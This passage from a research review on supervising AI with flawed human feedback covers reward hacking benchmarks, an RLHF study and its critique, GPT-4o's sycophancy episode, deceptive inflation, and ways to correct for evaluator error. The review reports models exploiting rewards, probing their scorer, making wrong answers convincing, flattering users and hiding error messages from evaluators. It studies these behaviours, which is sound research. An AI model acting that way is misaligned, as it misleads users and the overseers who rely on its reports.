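*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple grid-based safety tests for language models and found that agents with up to 14 billion parameters still exploited flawed rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model that had more reinforcement learning, and found that R1-Zero exploited faults in the same tasks substantially more often. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that the training method can matter as well as general ability.

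By contrast, *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models did better. It gave coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests on the finished programs. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden test results was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but it remained even for the strongest models. A plausible explanation is that weaker models can satisfy the tests they see but, unlike stronger models, can't build what the specification describes. If so, these results resemble River Raid more than the traffic simulation.

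A capable agent may also investigate its evaluator. In August 2026, the AI-testing research organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents which attacked another company during an evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Training a model to win human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training a model on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes people worse at judging its output. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

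The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers judged answers to the questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

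| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After the model was trained, reviewers still used the full three minutes for questions and spent slightly longer on programs, so they had not become lazier. The model's arguments became more consistent, and the evidence it invented became more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test a reviewer wrote. One of these passed only 27% of the full test suite. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58%, but such programs typically failed the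 reviewer's first test.

When the researchers rewarded actual correctness in a further experiment, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

However, the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the software cut them to about 480 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened versions did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story. The model being trained therefore usually could not find the right answer, and its reward could improve only through more persuasive arguments.

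Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training with the general reward model but did not repeat the human study. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but one of their results counts against this. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text evidently prevented the model from learning the task, but the older model or the lack of reasoning may have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

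The programming results are less affected. The software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics say in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues argue that many companies also shorten text during training, and that they themselves withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate reviewers with no time to read them.

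The human study is still evidence that optimisation can make wrong outputs more convincing, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training does so, because a developer would normally give the model the material it needs. In the original experiment, neither the model nor the reward model had enough information, and in the corrected version both did. The most relevant experiment would let only the model read the whole story, because in hard-to-supervise tasks the model may have information that its evaluator lacks.

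### Sycophancy and user feedback

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the underlying model, GPT-4o. The model became markedly more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

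Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial could not easily have exposed the problem, because it relied on the same kind of judgement that the model had learned to score well on.

User feedback may be especially prone to this error. Chandna and colleagues distinguish user feedback from that of paid annotators and accept that optimising for it has misled people in practice. Users are plausibly more susceptible because they rate answers about their own work and opinions, so they are the ones being flattered. But paid annotators can make the same error. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed answers that were sycophantic, assertive or long.

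How much a bias in ratings changes a model depends on how strongly training optimises for those ratings. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward for an answer as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the probability that the answer is truly acceptable, s is the strength of some feature that evaluators reward but that does not make the answer acceptable, and α is the weight on acceptability. The paper is not specifically about sycophancy, but flattery fits the role of s.

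Suppose α is 0.5. A candid answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.5, while a flattering one with q = 0.5 and s = 0.9 gets 0.7. In a standard form of this training, the model maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from its original behaviour. The best solution multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.2 / λ). If the model flatters 10% of the time before training, the result is as follows.

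| Penalty λ | Share of answers that flatter | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 56% |

The evaluators' bias is the same in every row, and only the optimisation pressure changes. A more capable model could also amplify this error by predicting its users better and tailoring its flattery to each person. If tailoring raised the reward for flattery from 0.7 to 0.8, the model would flatter 69% of the time at λ = 0.1 instead of 45%.

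### Errors in AI-written research

Bowkis and colleagues worry about what happens when AI agents carry out alignment research and people use the results to decide whether the next model is safe. They accept that human research contains undetected errors too, but give five reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to spot:

- Training on human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers miss.
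- AI agents make mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers don't look for them.
- Agents share weights, data and training methods, so their errors are more closely linked.
- Agents produce more research than people can review carefully.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

Optimisation pressure has the best experimental support. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, an imperfect reward became misleading under pressure, and some of the programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed tests that reviewers wrote themselves. But human researchers also write for approval from journals and funders, so the argument holds only if AI agents face greater pressure, and if the people who review their research have the same blind spots as the evaluators who trained them. A specialist who repeats an experiment may catch a mistake that a hurried annotator missed.

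It is less clear that unfamiliar mistakes are harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A person would probably avoid this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. But unfamiliar mistakes can also be easy to spot, like the nonsensical evidence in some answers from Wen and colleagues' untrained model.

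How easily people notice errors may depend on how they look for them. When Chandna and colleagues tested the published version of Wen and colleagues' model, they found that it chose answer B for 88.5% of the questions, which Wen and colleagues had not known. A reviewer who reads one answer at a time has little chance of noticing this pattern, but a simple count across all the answers reveals it. Automated checks could therefore catch some mistakes that careful reading would miss, if someone thinks of the right check.

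The arguments about linked errors and volume are stronger together than apart. As with the ten papers that all relied on one theory, extra studies add little if their errors are linked. Suppose researchers average the results of n studies of equal quality, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average is then as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent studies. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 studies are worth 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 studies are worth 4.98. The limit is five, however many studies the agents produce.

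Nobody has measured this correlation for AI-written alignment research. Human researchers share textbooks and methods, so their errors are correlated too. Developers could try to reduce the correlation between AI agents by using models from different companies, although models with similar training data may still share mistakes. Shared weights can also make correction easier, because someone who finds a fault in one agent's work knows where to look in the work of its copies.

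Reviewers also have less time for each paper as the number of papers grows. A team with 100 hours could spend ten hours on each of 10 papers but only half an hour on each of 200. Agents could help by selecting the most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust the agents' selection. The problem gets worse if agents also devise the measures they use to judge progress, because a flaw in one measure would affect every later study that tried to improve on it.

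The concern about arguments that people cannot follow is the most speculative, because it is about future research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such arguments might use concepts foreign to human thought, or rules of thumb a model has learned from enormous amounts of data. A computer can check each step of a formal proof for some mathematical results, even if no person understands the whole proof. But people would still have to judge whether the theorem describes the real system and whether its assumptions hold, and these judgements may be systematically flawed.

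Reviewers could also refuse to rely on any argument they don't understand. That would avoid some false approvals, but it might mean rejecting a correct solution. A developer under pressure to release a model may not accept that risk, particularly if the agents' earlier arguments have been right whenever people could check them.

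## Whether the goal can be recovered by modelling human mistakes

If developers knew exactly how evaluators go wrong, they could work back from flawed feedback to the intended behaviour, much as a shopkeeper whose scales read 50 grams too high can subtract 50. Correcting for errors in human judgement requires a model of mistakes, which describes how people's goals lead to their actual choices. Such a model is hard to verify, because behaviour alone doesn't show which choices are mistakes.

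### The usual assumption about choices

Researchers call the inference of goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, because it starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. To do this, it has to assume something about how well people pursue their goals, usually that they choose better options more often:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b)), summed over the available options b

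Here R(a) is the value of option a to the person, and β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 0 the choice is random, and if β is very large the person almost always picks the best option. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry rule, so ordinary training on comparisons already includes a model of human mistakes. In that model, a person can choose a worse option by mistake, but the best option is always the most common choice, so the model assumes that majority errors don't happen.

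Suppose a reviewer repeatedly chooses between a plain program that works and a heavily commented one that fails. The working program is worth 1 more to the reviewer, and β is 1, but comments make any program seem worth 2 more than it is. The failing program therefore seems worth 1 more than the working one, and the reviewer picks the working one only 27% of the time. From 1,000 such choices, a learner that assumes noisy rationality will estimate that the working program is worth 1 less than the failing one (95% confidence interval about 0.86 to 1.14).

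A learner that knew how comments affect the reviewer's choices could correct for the effect, and other comparisons would help it find the effect. Given two working programs, one with comments and one without, the reviewer would choose the commented one 88% of the time. This shows that comments influence the choice, but not whether they mislead the reviewer or the reviewer likes them. If comments mislead the reviewer, the developer should train the model to ignore them, but if the reviewer likes them, the model should write more.

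### Goal inference with unlimited data

In an essay, Christiano describes the "easy goal inference problem", in which data and computing power are unlimited. Given a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this version of the problem wide open.

He argues that a more accurate model of a person is normally better, but a perfectly accurate one only reproduces what the person would do, mistakes included. In training on feedback, such a model would be an evaluation simulator. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of mistakes to determine which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard. Accuracy can't guide this choice, because it doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

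Christiano doubts that anyone can simply write down a model of human mistakes. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and he expects describing their imperfections to be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising might well be "reproductive success", which is not the goal developers want to recover.

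Christiano thinks goal inference can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of mistakes is roughly right. He thinks it probably can't work for designing a city or running a company. Hard-to-supervise tasks fall outside these narrow domains by definition. He still thinks it is worth building systems that infer what users want and help them get it, but he objects to assuming that a good model of mistakes will emerge along the way.

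### The same behaviour with opposite goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this difficulty. They describe a person by a goal and a planner, meaning whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including biases. An observer knows what the person would do in every situation and has to infer both the goal and the planner. Their first theorem is that every goal fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour.

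To apply their construction to the two programs, suppose the reviewer now always picks the commented, failing one. At least five explanations fit.

| Planner | Value of working program | Value of commented program | What a system with this goal would write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the more valuable program | 0 | 1 | The failing program |
| Anti-rational: picks the less valuable program | 0 | −1 | The working program |
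| Indifferent: picks the commented program regardless of value | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Misled: adds 2 for comments, then picks the higher total | 1 | 0 | The working program |
| Misled and reversed: swaps the sign of each value, adds 2 for comments, then picks the higher total | −1 | 0 | The failing program |

The anti-rational explanation leads to the working program only because the reviewer got this choice wrong. When the reviewer chooses well, the same explanation would lead to the worse option. Observing the reviewer in more situations doesn't rule out any of these types of explanation, because each can be extended to match whatever the reviewer does next.

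Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and goal together. They argue that this favours the wrong explanations:

1. A planner and goal together determine the behaviour, so a program that describes them needs only a few more lines to output the behaviour. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
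2. A program that describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to output the rational, anti-rational or indifferent explanation. The rational one, for example, assigns a value of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
3. Those three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex. It would have to record the size of every bias and explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If each extra bit of description halves an explanation's initial probability, one that needs 20 more bits starts out about a million times less probable.

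The problem of opposite goals doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the goal leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so even if the reasonable explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation has the shortest description, but they would need to know that explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code. They also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

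If a system acts on the goal it infers without any assumption about the planner, then whatever it does, some goal consistent with the behaviour would make its shortfall at least half of the largest possible. Modelling mistakes can also give a system a reason to overrule people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served an irrational person's goal would take control away from that person. If it had inferred the wrong goal, it might treat the person's objections as further mistakes.

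### Assumptions that people share

People nevertheless often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour alone, but developers can build them into a system.

Their result therefore leaves open how much developers would have to assume. To rule out the opposite goal, they may only need to assume that people usually get what they want more often than chance. They would need a more specific assumption to decide whether the reviewer likes comments or is misled by them.

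Some researchers supply such an assumption by specifying the form of a bias, such as short-sighted planning. They then estimate its strength together with the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also see promise in a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. In both cases, the result depends partly on the biases or starting point the researchers choose.

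Asking people about their mistakes helps only if the developer also assumes that what they say about themselves is reliable. The reviewer, for example, would probably say that the program should work and that comments are no substitute for that. But a complete record of behaviour already includes this answer, along with the person's answer to every other question.

Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons for doubt. People are only partly aware of their own biases, and their judgements of what is rational vary between cultures. In one study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people say they value.

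This evidence shows that people's statements can't settle every case, but they could still reveal mistakes that people recognise when someone points them out. Such statements are much less useful when people misunderstand the intended behaviour, because people will defend judgements that follow from their misconception.

How someone reaches a decision can also distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call, which ends the hand. She may want to win and believe from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe from his confident play that he is ahead. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when those chances were high or low. But this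 works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The evaluators who approved the robot hand knew what they wanted but were wrong about what had happened. This kind of mistake may be easier to model than human irrationality in general, because it depends on what they saw and what they concluded from it.

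Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add such beliefs to the standard model. Let G be the total reward for everything the AI did. An evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and considers several courses of events possible. V(o) is the average of G over those possibilities, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. The chance that the evaluator prefers o to another observation o′ is

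P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(o) − V(o′)]))

If evaluators see everything, V equals G, and enough comparisons determine G up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. If they see only part of what happened, ordinary training still assigns V(o) to whatever the AI actually did. With unlimited data, this produces an AI that maximises how good its work looks.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observation, at least one of two problems occurs when this behaviour differs from the best behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes evaluators overestimate its work more than the best behaviour would, and so appears to do better. In overjustification, it makes them underestimate its work less than the best behaviour would, but doing so makes the real outcome worse.

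In their two examples, an assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the assistant may have skipped it, or may have failed to install it and hidden the error. If the evaluator rarely suspects a hidden error, the assistant learns to hide errors. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A sceptical evaluator assumes that the assistant skipped the installation, so the assistant learns to produce a long log, even though the evaluator would prefer not to read it.

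### What feedback reveals when beliefs are known

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps, but may not be enough to recover the goal. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, and the feedback shows that this log is worth 4. Success could be worth 5 with errors visible and 3 with errors suppressed, or 0 with errors visible and 8 with errors suppressed. Both pairs average 4 and fit all the feedback, but an assistant trained on the second pair would suppress errors.

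Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of every change to G that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's possible beliefs. Collecting more comparisons of the same observations can't reduce it.

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training on the two software examples, with two settings of the evaluator's beliefs in each. The simulated evaluator followed their formula exactly, and the learner knew the evaluator's beliefs. Ordinary training didn't find the best behaviour in any of the four cases, while belief-aware training found it in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors because the feedback was ambiguous. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there as well. The test shows that the correction can work when its assumptions hold, but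 no human evaluators took part.

Developers would never know real evaluators' beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. This result wouldn't protect a developer who had overlooked a major misconception. Evaluators also don't form probabilities over everything a complex system might have done, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling evaluators' expectations about the features that matter to them.

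### Modelling beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025) develop that suggestion in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They want to treat feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. If evaluators approve of the robot hand's behaviour because they think it is holding the object, their approval should count in favour of grasping.

A human belief model lists the features that matter, the strength of each feature in an output, and the strength the evaluator believes it has. It can also limit which weights the evaluator might give to the features. An output's true value is the sum of the actual strengths, each multiplied by its feature's weight. The evaluator's score is the same sum calculated with the believed strengths. The learner infers the weights from the scores, then applies them to the actual strengths.

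Lang and Forré illustrate this with programs judged on four features. The scores below, added for illustration, assume weights of −5 for a vulnerability, −3 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 4 for validity. Programs D and E each contain a vulnerability, but the evaluator notices only the one in E.

| Program | Believed vulnerability | Believed syntax error | Believed simplicity | Believed validity | Score |
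|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The learner doesn't know the weights, but can work them out from the scores. The evaluator's score of 4 for program D shows that validity is worth 4. Subtracting 4 from the scores of A and B gives −3 for a syntax error and 1 for simplicity, and subtracting it from E's score gives −5 for a vulnerability. Program D really has a vulnerability, so its corrected value is 4 − 5 = −1.

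If the learner used actual features instead of beliefs, D and E would have identical features but different scores. A least-squares fit would put the weight of a vulnerability at −2.5, half its true value of −5. Without program E, the belief-aware learner couldn't determine this weight. A weight of +1 would fit as well as −5, so the learner might treat vulnerabilities as desirable.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no ambiguity remains. This holds if evaluators are shown outputs varied enough that the features they believe they see can be combined to reproduce the actual features of every possible output. Evaluators may miss a fault in many outputs, but they must notice it in some. If they never recognise a certain kind of vulnerability, their scores contain no information about how bad it is.

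The learner also needs evidence that program D has a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it, and this evidence must come from a better source than the evaluator's judgement. The method is therefore more likely to work when the evaluator lacks facts than when the criteria are unclear. A reviewer who doesn't know what makes a research direction promising may see every feature correctly but give the features the wrong weights, and the method would then recover those wrong weights.

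The choice of features raises Christiano's problem again. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" always fits, but specifying how good each output is would require already knowing the goal. A belief model is useful only if it is easier to specify than the goal.

### Covering the true belief model

Since nobody has a complete list of the features an evaluator cares about, Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement. One belief model covers another if, for every set of weights the second allows, the first allows a set that gives the same true values and the same scores. If a model is complete and covers the evaluator's true belief model, the learner can use it to recover the correct values without knowing the true model.

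For example, an evaluator may think only about "vulnerabilities", while the learner tracks two types separately. The learner's model covers the evaluator's if the two types add up to the evaluator's concept, both in the program and in the evaluator's beliefs about it. But the extra detail can create ambiguity, because if evaluators only notice the two types together, their scores determine the sum of the two weights but not each weight. Assuming that both types are equally bad would remove this ambiguity.

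Lang and Forré work through a similar case in which a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The evaluator looks from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. A model that allows different rewards for mirror-image positions leaves ambiguity, because a bonus in one row and an equal penalty in the other cancel out in the evaluator's scores. The model is complete if it requires these positions to have equal rewards, and it then covers the belief model of an evaluator who doesn't care about orientation.

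They also propose a way to build a covering model for real tasks, using a large AI model's internal activity as the list of features. Other researchers have found that simple linear calculations can extract many human concepts from such activity. The procedure has three steps:

1. Create a version of the AI model that represents each output as the evaluator understands it.
2. Train a linear probe on that version's internal activity to predict the evaluator's scores.
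3. Apply the same probe to the original model's internal activity when it has access to everything that happened.

The first step is the most speculative. If evaluators lack only information, developers could give the same AI model only what the evaluators saw. Given only the video of the robot hand, the model might also represent the object as held, so the probe would associate the high score with grasping. When the model then received the true positions, it would represent no grasp and the probe would give a low score.

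If evaluators see everything but misunderstand some of it, the AI model has to misunderstand the same things. Lang and Forré suggest prompting or fine-tuning it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. But a prompt may change the model's answers without changing its internal representations, and an earlier version's misunderstandings may differ from people's.

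The 2025 paper contains theorems and worked examples but no experiments. Lang and Forré recommend starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs are known, so that researchers can calculate the ambiguity in advance and compare the results with their predictions. They also suggest testing the first step separately by checking whether a model prompted to think like an evaluator stops representing the features that the evaluator would miss.

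## Training methods that allow for errors nobody can locate

Some training methods are designed to work without a detailed model of human mistakes. Developers who use them don't have to know which judgements are wrong, but they still have to assume something about the errors.

| Method | What it assumes about the errors | Trusted information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on cases that people judge reliably | People know which cases those are, and the model extends the intended behaviour to harder ones | Correct labels for easy cases |
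| Estimate which labels to trust | Wrong labels leave a trace that a detector can learn from a similar task | Correct labels for that similar task |
| Tell the model how good its evaluator is | Developers can describe the evaluator's faults, and the model can imagine an evaluator without them | Accurate descriptions of evaluators |
| Let an opponent overturn some human answers in a debate | People are wrong on no more than a certain share of questions | An upper limit on that share |

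### Training on cases that people judge reliably

The simplest response to unreliable feedback is to leave it out. Developers train the model on cases that people judge well and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, using problems from the three lowest levels as the easy cases and problems from the two highest as the hard ones.

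If the training labels cover only easy cases and are all correct, the model has no mistakes to copy, but a model that simulates the evaluators would still fit those labels as well as an honest model. Developers also have to know which cases people judge reliably, and they can't detect a shared misconception from how confident people are.

Even ordinary ability doesn't always carry over. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated the difficulty of every question in six benchmarks, using the results of more than 4,000 language models on each. Their formula resembles the Bradley–Terry rule, with a model and a question as the two competitors:

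P(the model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, training sometimes made a model less accurate. The pattern was broadly the same for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

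This experiment measured how hard cases were for models, but developers would choose training cases by how well people can judge them, which can be very different. For example, the number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Cases that people find easy may therefore include some that models find hard, which would give a model more varied practice than a single group in this experiment did.

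The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, but reinforcement learning often does better. *Wan-R1* (2026) compared the two methods on video models trained on easy mazes. The fine-tuned model scored 40.1% on easy mazes and 6.0% on hard ones, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 97.0% and 57.2%. Both scores fell by more than 30 percentage points, but the model trained with reinforcement learning kept 59% of its original score and the fine-tuned model kept 15%.

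*MetaLint* (2025) describes a similar weakness of fine-tuning in models that check code for bad practices. Fine-tuning on easy, automatically generated examples made one model worse at finding violations of harder, hand-picked rules, and the researchers relied on a later stage of preference training to improve generalisation. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), every method except plain fine-tuning improved results on harder versions of the training tasks. When the researchers kept the procedure but changed how they represented the task, the gains were close to zero or negative until they used a two-stage curriculum. A hard-to-supervise task may differ from its easy counterpart in both difficulty and representation.

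Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee success on harder versions of a task either. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained models to find several strings of text for which a function gives the same output. They describe failures on harder equations even though the model had used a correct strategy in training, so neither a weak starting model nor an exploited reward can explain those failures.

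In all these tests, the hard cases are longer or more complicated than the easy ones, but they are not especially likely to mislead a person. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) came closer to the problem of human error in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, where they tested what happens when some other feature of the data is more prominent to the model than truth. In one method, they trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge harder material. They also tested methods that use no correct labels.

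In one test, the model chose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with a randomly picked one of the two. This mention lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method, including the probe trained on easy cases, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

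The easy-to-hard probe had one clear success. With the larger of two language models, a probe trained on comparisons of numbers could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. It scored a randomly chosen safe sequence higher than a randomly chosen malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the smaller model and 50% for guessing.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but every method they tested was about equally confident in both. This is a warning for tasks with unclear criteria, where developers most want a model to signal that it doesn't know. Combining several methods only partly solved these problems. The experiments covered prompts and probes but not fine-tuning, so they don't show how a fully trained model would behave.

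Benchmarks have answer keys, so these researchers could see when generalisation failed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't directly measure generalisation to a task that nobody can evaluate. In their example, developers want an AI agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They might train the agent on something easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent could become excellent at predicting their results and still design bad experiments. Developers would need either a theory of generalisation that could predict the outcome of this training or a better way to judge the experiments.

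### Estimating which labels to trust

Developers could instead collect labels for the hard task and try to discard the wrong ones. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this for a weak model that supervises a stronger one. A trust function gives each of the weak model's answers a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the answer is right. The method has five steps:

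1. The weak model answers questions whose correct answers are known, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the weak model's internal activity in its last layer as it finishes each answer.
3. They train a small neural network to predict from this activity whether the answer is right. This network is the trust function.
4. The weak model answers new questions that have no correct labels, and the trust function scores its answers.
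5. The researchers keep the answers with the highest scores and train the strong model on them.

The method relies on a model's internal activity containing evidence of a mistake that its answer doesn't show. To test it, Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared students trained on the most trusted labels with students trained on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels or correct labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

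| Task and student | Weak supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
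| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On general knowledge and mathematics, students trained with filtering did almost as well as those trained on correct labels. In chess, the OLMo2 student closed only part of the gap, while the Qwen3 student did better than one trained on the official answers.

One reason for the Qwen3 result is that some official answers were not the best moves. A chess engine rated many of the trusted moves that the answer key marked wrong as stronger than the official ones. But replacing the trusted moves with the official ones lowered the student's score only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles. The trust function favoured easier puzzles, and a random selection with the same mix of difficulty reproduced part of the gain for smaller students but none for larger ones.

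A preference for easy items brings back the problem of easy-to-hard generalisation. If a supervisor is wrong about every item of a certain kind, even a perfect trust function can only remove those items. The student then gets no training on them and has to generalise from the remaining items.

The trust function for chess used a modest amount of trusted data. With 1,000 labelled examples, it scored a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 76% for 100 examples and 96% for 50,000. The trusted examples can come from a different benchmark. For the mathematics results, the researchers trained the trust function on MATH and used it on another set of problems. But it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

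Developers also have to decide how high a score is high enough. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking a small sample of labels from the target task. If n labels in the sample score above some threshold and a share r of them is wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate above that threshold is no more than

r + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

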